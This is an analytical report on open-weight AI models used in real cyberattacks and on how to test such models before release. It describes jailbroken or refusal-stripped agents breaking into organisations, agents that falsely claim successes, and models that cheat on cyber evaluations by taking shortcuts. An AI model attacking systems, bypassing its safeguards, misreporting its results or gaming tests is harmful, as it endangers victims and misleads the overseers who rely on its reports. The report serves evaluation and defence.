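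Shankar paid $210 for computing, or about $42 per account. He judged the agents far worse than most human hackers, but thought the low price mattered more. He also found the agents too cautious and passive at first, so removing a model's refusals doesn't automatically make it a determined attacker.

This was a single trial that Shankar designed, ran and reported himself. Most people don't have a collection of old websites with weak security, so his results may not apply to them. He also didn't run the original models for comparison, so it is unclear how much removing refusals contributed.

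### Break-ins in autumn 2026

The strongest evidence that open-weight agents have been used in crime or espionage comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports Unit 42's finding that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. They gained access or took data at ten of the organisations.

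The attackers used Cairn, a free scaffold that gives a model a goal and records each result as a new fact. They ran 13 of the 25 operations with GLM-5.2, eight with DeepSeek V4 Flash and four with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They seem to have tried Pro after Flash failed against a target. None of the models refused, although the attackers had done little to prevent refusals.

People typically supplied a target and a one-line goal, and operations then lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. But in at least one case, someone had gathered information about the target's remote-access system beforehand. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran the whole campaign, and has moderate confidence that the aim was to collect intelligence for China.

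The victims included a standards body, a semiconductor company and an American teachers' union, where Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. Agents often report successes that didn't happen, so a scaffold's own log is weaker evidence than confirmation from the victim.

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* describes a larger campaign and provides some of that confirmation. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use Cairn against more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops, from 25 September. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Reuters identified the victims by reviewing the activity. The farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja confirmed incidents but described them as limited, and two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. Reuters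 could not determine how much data the hacker took.

The hacker gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and a successful break-in usually took them about 23 hours. Fagerland put the total cost at roughly $5,000, or $50 per success. The success rate was about 8%, but the hacker could move on to the next site. The campaign appears to have combined DeepSeek with Anthropic's Claude Code, so it doesn't show what an open-weight model could have done alone.

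A third report concerns a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, the security company Malbear Labs found more than 70 transcripts of an agent running on DeepSeek Flash. The operator had used a jailbreak, and the transcripts contained no refusals. The agent worked for more than two weeks and changed its approach when security software blocked it. The operator set limits and sent brief messages such as "Go on".

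The transcripts show the agent extracting passwords and private keys. The agent also reported reaching millions of patient records. Malbear's account leaves unclear whether any victim confirmed these claims, how much data left the network and whether the agent breached all 13 organisations.

Investigators disagree about how sophisticated such agents are. Unit 42 concluded that the attackers it studied had used AI to increase the number and range of their attacks, but not their complexity. Fagerland was more impressed, citing a case in which the agents failed against a large company's main application, searched for related systems and found a subtle flaw in one after hours of trial and error. Both views could be right if most successes come from easy targets and a few from long searches.

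### When people did much of the work

An earlier campaign shows that calling a model an "agent" can exaggerate its role. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker compromised more than 600 FortiGate security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed management pages, without exploiting a flaw in the devices.

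The attacker, whom AWS describes as a person of low to medium skill, used AI services throughout to write tools and plan the attacks. When a plan failed, the attacker often couldn't adapt it, and gave up on well-protected systems. AWS found that at least two commercial AI providers were involved but didn't name them.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru linked the campaign to CyberStrikeAI, one of the scaffolds that Peng and colleagues tested, and names Claude and DeepSeek as the AI services the attacker used. According to Cyber Security News, analysts at Cyber and Ramen found that DeepSeek produced the attack plans and Claude helped carry out vulnerability assessments. They counted more than 2,500 devices in 106 countries that the attacker's system had processed, but not necessarily compromised. The attacker therefore used an open-weight model, but apparently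 as a commercial service and alongside a closed model.

Unit 42 documented a separate operation in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek in a scaffold called Hermes Agent. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent received an initial task, then chose which products to attack, found public exploit code and looked for vulnerable systems. Every autonomous attempt that Unit 42 recovered failed because the targets either required a login or lacked a setting the exploit needed. But working manually, the attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

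Unit 42 thinks the agent nearly succeeded, because it would have gotten in if its targets had been configured less carefully. That is plausible, but the agent had checked only about 40 of the more than 25,000 systems it had found for one product. It could select targets by itself, but its record doesn't show that it could complete an attack.

The evidence of autonomy is stronger for JADEPUFFER, an extortion campaign, but the model is unknown. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of code from an attack that ended by destroying a database. At one point, the attacker diagnosed a failed login and issued a working fix within 31 seconds. Clark argues that this speed and the explanatory comments throughout the code point to an AI agent.

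In the JADEPUFFER attack, an agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records but never saved the key, so paying the ransom wouldn't have recovered them. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) argues that a person still directed the agent and seemed unskilled. Although the agent corrected itself quickly, a person could have set the goal and left the details to the model. Sysdig later reported that the same operator had returned with purpose-built ransomware. Nobody has identified the model, so the attack isn't evidence about either open or closed models.

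Criminals also build products around closed models. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by Cato Networks into Trim, a Russian-speaking seller. In June 2026 Trim advertised a scanning platform that used a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue critical vulnerabilities and used the open-weight GLM-5 to write reports. Trim had earlier recommended GLM-5 and other open models as substitutes when Claude refused. Trim apparently preferred the more capable closed model for the difficult work even though it required a jailbreak. The evidence is an advertisement, which doesn't show that the platform broke into anything.

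### Tools, decoys and a false alarm

Some widely reported cases show only that an attack tool exists. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* reported that PromptLock locally ran gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models.

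Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. PromptLock didn't function outside the laboratory.

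Accounts differ about how badly ESET misjudged PromptLock. iTnews says the company took the files for working criminal ransomware, while CyberScoop reports that ESET said at the time the code looked unfinished or experimental. Either way, PromptLock is real software built on an open-weight model, but it was not part of a crime.

Villager is a penetration-testing scaffold from a Chinese group called Cyberspike. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), of the security company Straiker, report in *Cyberspike Villager* that it combines DeepSeek models with standard security tools and had about 10,000 downloads. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* relays Straiker's warning that attackers already use Villager, but that can't be confirmed from a download count. Hackread's *China-Linked AI Pentest Tool 'Villager' Raises Concern After 10K Downloads* adds that a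 test script in the package connects to Cyberspike's own servers, so a tool that uses an open-weight model may still depend on someone else's computers.

HexStrike AI gives a model of the user's choice access to about 150 security tools. In March 2026, Zenity Labs caught someone connecting it to a model server that Zenity had left open as a decoy, but the user set no target. Another visitor to the decoy tried to run a different hacking agent, Strix, against a French auction site, and Zenity's system blocked the attempt. Both visitors were using someone else's computing power to prepare or attempt attacks, but there is no evidence that either broke into a target.

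Clark (2026) reports in *LLMjacking evolved* that in June 2026 Sysdig watched an attack tool under development send requests to an exposed server. The tool requested at least seven models by name, including three closed models and a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with its refusals removed. All of its targets were private systems set up for practice, so Clark leaves open whether the developer had a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was illegal.

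The security company Symantec captured an agent with a more openly criminal purpose that summer. Its operators had instructed it to steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, working for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the decoy never ran the agent's tools, so the capture doesn't show what the agent could do.

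### Why the number of reported cases says little

A company that runs a closed model has a record of the misuse it detects and can publish that record. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests from an account it linked to the Hermes Agent operation. OpenAI had disabled the account before Unit 42 shared any information. Anthropic has published detailed cases of criminals using Claude, and Infosecurity Magazine described some of them in an article that also covered PromptLock.

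Nobody has an equivalent record when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware. The victim may find traces of the intrusion, but those traces may not show which model was used. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports Symantec's observation that hijacking somebody else's server also keeps the operators anonymous and protects them from account bans. Clark adds that the server's owner might notice only an open connection and heavier use.

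Attackers don't always run open-weight models privately. The Hermes Agent attacker used DeepSeek's model through the company's own service, so the company could in principle have seen the requests. However, a company that can see requests may not check them for misuse or publish what it finds.

Investigators learned about many of these cases because an attacker made a mistake or used a server that somebody was watching:

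| Case | Model | What revealed the activity |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 companies | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude | The hacker's Cairn page was open to the internet |
| European telecommunications company | DeepSeek Flash | The attacker left a working directory unprotected |
| Hermes Agent operation | DeepSeek | The agent accidentally published the attacker's files |
| FortiGate campaign | DeepSeek and Claude | The attacker stored plans and tools on a public server |
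| Tool under development | Seven requested, open and closed | The developer used a model server that Sysdig monitored |
| JADEPUFFER | Unknown | Sysdig captured the attack code, but not the agent's configuration |

The known cases therefore overrepresent careless attackers. A more careful group might be more skilled, or might use uncensored models more often, without appearing in this evidence.

A small number of reports can't show that attacks using open-weight models are rare, or that many more remain hidden, because nobody knows what fraction of attacks is discovered. Suppose providers discover and report one in ten attacks that use closed models, while investigators discover and report one in 200 that use privately run open models. Ten reports of each kind would then represent 100 attacks with closed models and 2,000 with open ones. But if users of open models were so careless that investigators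 discovered and reported one in five of their attacks, ten reports would represent only 50.

Publicity can also inflate the count. Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to emphasise new threats. PromptLock was briefly miscounted as a criminal case, and decoys attract experiments as well as serious attacks. For a better estimate, incident investigators would need to record which model was behind each intrusion they examine, and note the many cases where they cannot identify one.

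## How should an open-weight model be tested before release?

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what a capable attacker could do with them, both now and after better scaffolds appear. A good test uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse, runs it in strong scaffolds with a generous budget, and checks every claimed success independently. Underestimating an open-weight model's abilities matters more than underestimating a closed model's, because the developer can't withdraw the copies other people hold.

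### What the test should include

| Part of the test | What testers can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| A version of the model that doesn't refuse | That a model that failed lacked the skill |
| A strong plain agent and at least one specialised scaffold | That the model, not the software around it, caused a failure |
| More attempts and rounds until scores stop rising | That the score is close to the model's limit |
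| Separate results for stateful and resettable targets | That the score applies to a particular kind of target |
| Long cyber ranges as well as short tasks | That the model can or can't complete a whole attack |
| Cost per success | That an attacker could or couldn't afford the attack |

Testers should remove the model's refusals and test the altered version, because the refusals are not hard to remove. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimates that current protections withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights. Testers should also run the ordinary release, in case the alteration has damaged the model's skills.

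A tester who uses only one scaffold can badly underestimate a model's ability to carry out attacks. In *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, Underhill (2026) describes a test in which Lasso Security, a cybersecurity company, had five models make 1,000 attacks on simulated AI applications, using two scaffolds. The average success rate was similar in both, but Kimi K2.6 succeeded about 24% of the time in one and 1% in the other. The second scaffold was built for Anthropic's models, and the software that translated Kimi's messages ended its attacks after an average of one turn instead of 14.

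Many specialised frameworks do worse than a plain agent, so testers should compare several on practice tasks and use the best one for the final test. If they ran them all on the final test and kept the highest score, that score would partly reflect luck.

Scores can also stay flat over a wide range of token budgets and still rise at larger ones. No model finished AISI's simulated corporate network on less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who raised the budget from 1 million to 20 million would have seen no complete attacks and might have stopped there. Recording the number of steps the agent reached would have shown whether it was still progressing.

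Testers should report results for resettable and stateful targets separately, because an average would not represent performance on either. For resettable targets, they should report pass@k and the number of attempts. For stateful targets, they should count only the first attempt, and failures should have consequences, such as a locked account.

Short tasks and long ranges can also give different results, as they did for GLM-5.2. Long runs are expensive, so testers tend to do few of them, which leaves the success rate very uncertain. If an agent fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures.

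A low score can look less reassuring once testers calculate the cost per success. At AISI's estimate of $46 per run, GLM-5.2 would cost $920 per completed attack if it succeeded 5% of the time, and many criminals could afford that.

### Errors that raise or lower the score

Agents often misjudge their own success. In Lasso's tests, they claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and failed to claim another 30 that were real, or about one in six of their real successes. TechTalks' *Why benchmarking AI models in a vacuum* reports that self-grading would have given a success rate of about 42%, when the true rate was 25%. Those percentages imply about 720 runs, so they probably don't cover the full 1,000.

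Michael Sromin of Lasso recommends planting a secret in the target and checking whether the agent returns exactly that text. Where this isn't possible, he suggests a separate judge that doesn't know which scaffold the agent used. An exact match shows that the agent has the secret, but not how the agent obtained it, so testers also need to read the logs.

A model may pass a test by taking a shortcut, such as remembering a published answer, finding it online or exploiting a mistake in the test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting such runs as successes can overstate a model's ability, but counting them as failures can understate it, because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again. Using new tasks and changing the hidden strings that the model must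 find also reduce the problem.

The target can also mislead an agent. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, against a practice online shop. In half of the 450 runs, software between the agent and the shop changed certain responses after the shop had processed the request. The shop's security flaws remained, and the agent could still find genuine evidence of them by another route or through a later request.

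| What the agent needed to find | False evidence | Verified with true responses | Verified with false responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that lets an attacker send commands to the database | Recognised successful attacks always looked like failures | 44.0% | 0% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The first two views showed an empty basket that seemed to be the agent's own | 45.3% | 40.0% |
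| Password data in a login token | The first token lacked the data | 84.0% | 58.7% |

A finding counted as verified only if the agent obtained real evidence, reported the flaw and supported its report with what it had seen. False evidence did the most harm when it persisted. In the database task, it led agents to take a median of 14 extra actions, many of them repeats. Agents tried a different approach in 19 of the 75 runs but never recovered the proof. Doubling the time limit in a smaller follow-up test didn't help.

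A test whose targets contain no false evidence may overstate how well an agent would do against a defender who plants it. But a faulty practice application can create false evidence by accident and make the agent look weaker than it is. Testers should confirm that every task is solvable, check the target's own records, and report tests with deliberate deception separately.

### What official texts require

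The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including through recalls, since 2 August 2026, according to the site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

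Under the Code, developers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they consider relevant could. They must also test the model with scaffolds and tools similar to the ones people are expected to use with it. Test teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and staff who can find software bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Code gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. It also requires outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

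These rules support testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with realistic scaffolds and a large budget. But the Code's appendix on testing doesn't set a minimum number of attempts, and it doesn't require separate results for stateful targets or a figure for the cost per success.

An exception for models "similarly safe" to an earlier one could let a developer release a capable agent without outside testing. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks. If those benchmarks are chat-based, they could miss a large improvement in tool use. The developer must also know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk, but a weak test might not reveal one.

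Other official guidance treats elicitation as part of the test. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says testers need to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities, because prompts and tools can improve a model after training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes elicitation experiments and debugging among the steps in its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026).

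Developers' own practice is harder to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, with the Code's elicitation rule. It reports flexible token limits in some cyber tests, but newer models have since replaced the ones it covers. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a useful public example because the company trained the model on hacking tasks before release, although the study used only simple scaffolds.

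### After the weights are public

A model's weights don't change after release, but the scaffolds around them can improve. The Code therefore requires a safety margin between the measured risk and the highest acceptable risk. The margin must allow for later improvements, weak elicitation and safeguards that people bypass. The Code says it should be "appropriate" but doesn't give a size.

Past experiments suggest very different margins. The table below converts three earlier gains into changes in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), then applies each change to a hypothetical model that scores 5% before release.

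| Earlier improvement | Change in score | Odds multiplied by | A score of 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton agent's redesigned workflow, one attempt | 55% to 63% | 1.4 | 7% |
| PentestGPT v2's added components, with GPT-5.2 | 54% to 85% | 4.8 | 20% |
| Palisade's improved scaffold, with GPT-4o | 51% to 93% | 13 | 40% |

If the highest acceptable score were 25%, the developer could release the model based on the Princeton or PentestGPT result, but not on Palisade's. The two larger gains came from closed models, and the three gains may not apply to other tasks. This method also fails for a model that scores zero, because multiplying odds of zero still gives zero. In that case, the developer could start from the highest success rate the test hadn't ruled out, such as 26% after ten failures.

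A better way to set the margin would be to run last year's open-weight models in this year's scaffolds and measure how much their scores have risen. The Code already lists the accuracy of past assessments as something developers should take into account when setting a margin. But even with a good record of past gains, developers can't predict a sudden improvement in scaffolds.

Retesting can reveal when a margin was too small. Under the Code, developers must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also do so when new tools, more computing or new uses materially change the risk. The six-month schedule may stop covering an open-weight model once its developer releases a stronger closed one, because the open model may no longer count among the developer's most capable, even if it is still the best model attackers can run privately.

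Retesting after release can warn defenders and improve decisions about later models, but the developer can't recall the weights, so it makes sense to test as much as possible beforehand. The Code lists delaying public access to the weights as a possible safeguard, and Z.ai briefly limited GLM-5.3 to selected partners. During such a period, outside testers could try new scaffolds while the developer can still change its plans.

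### The dispute over release

The industry letter against prohibiting open weights had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI and several security companies, so CBS News's figure of more than 70 understates the letter's support.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they want defenders to have models as good as attackers' models, and they argue that public weights let more people find and fix problems. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion into its own systems is a good example of how open weights help defenders.

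AISI also recognises these benefits, but emphasises that developers permanently lose control of a model when they release its weights. It describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* recommends combining several protections, since none guarantees safety by itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved problems and notes that there is little research on safety tools for these models.

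Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter a few days later. He opposes a ban, partly because stopping American businesses from using open models wouldn't stop criminals. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main example of attackers having the advantage is biology, not hacking. The Centre for Future Generations proposes stricter release conditions as models become more capable, possibly limiting access to verified users.

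Many of the participants have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while NVIDIA and Microsoft sell the chips and cloud services that people use to run open ones.

A capability test can show whether a model completes a particular attack, how much that costs, and whether the model does better than open-weight models people can already download. The comparison matters because releasing a model weaker than these may add little to what attackers can do. Testers can also measure how well the model finds and fixes flaws for a defender.

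Testing can't settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more, although Amodei suggests it can. That also depends on how many people attack, how quickly organisations install fixes, and whether small organisations can afford to use the models. Test results also can't determine how much irreversible risk is acceptable in exchange for competition, privacy and independence from a few suppliers, or who should decide.

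### Cost, completeness and secrecy

Thorough testing is expensive, and hiring skilled people to build realistic ranges, adapt scaffolds and read logs probably costs more than computing. At the prices AISI used, 300 runs on its range would cost about $357 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $13,800 with GLM-5.2. Testers can save money by starting with short tasks and using long ranges only for models that do well. The short tasks must still let the model use tools, because testers could miss a dangerous model at the first stage if they only chatted with it.

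A test can show that an attack is possible under the test conditions, but even an expensive test can't prove that an attack is impossible, because someone may later build a better scaffold. A failed attempt shows only that the testers didn't achieve the attack with their scaffolds and budget, so they should publish the budget and the type of scaffold with every negative result.

Strong elicitation could also help attackers if testers published a working scaffold, detailed logs or the instructions that produced the best score. The Code lets developers leave sensitive details out of public summaries while giving the EU's AI Office fuller reports. Secrecy makes results harder to check, so a second team should repeat the most important tests under a confidentiality agreement. Attackers can use even a bare score to choose which model to download, though they can also find out by trial and error,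 as the attackers Unit 42 studied apparently did with two DeepSeek models.
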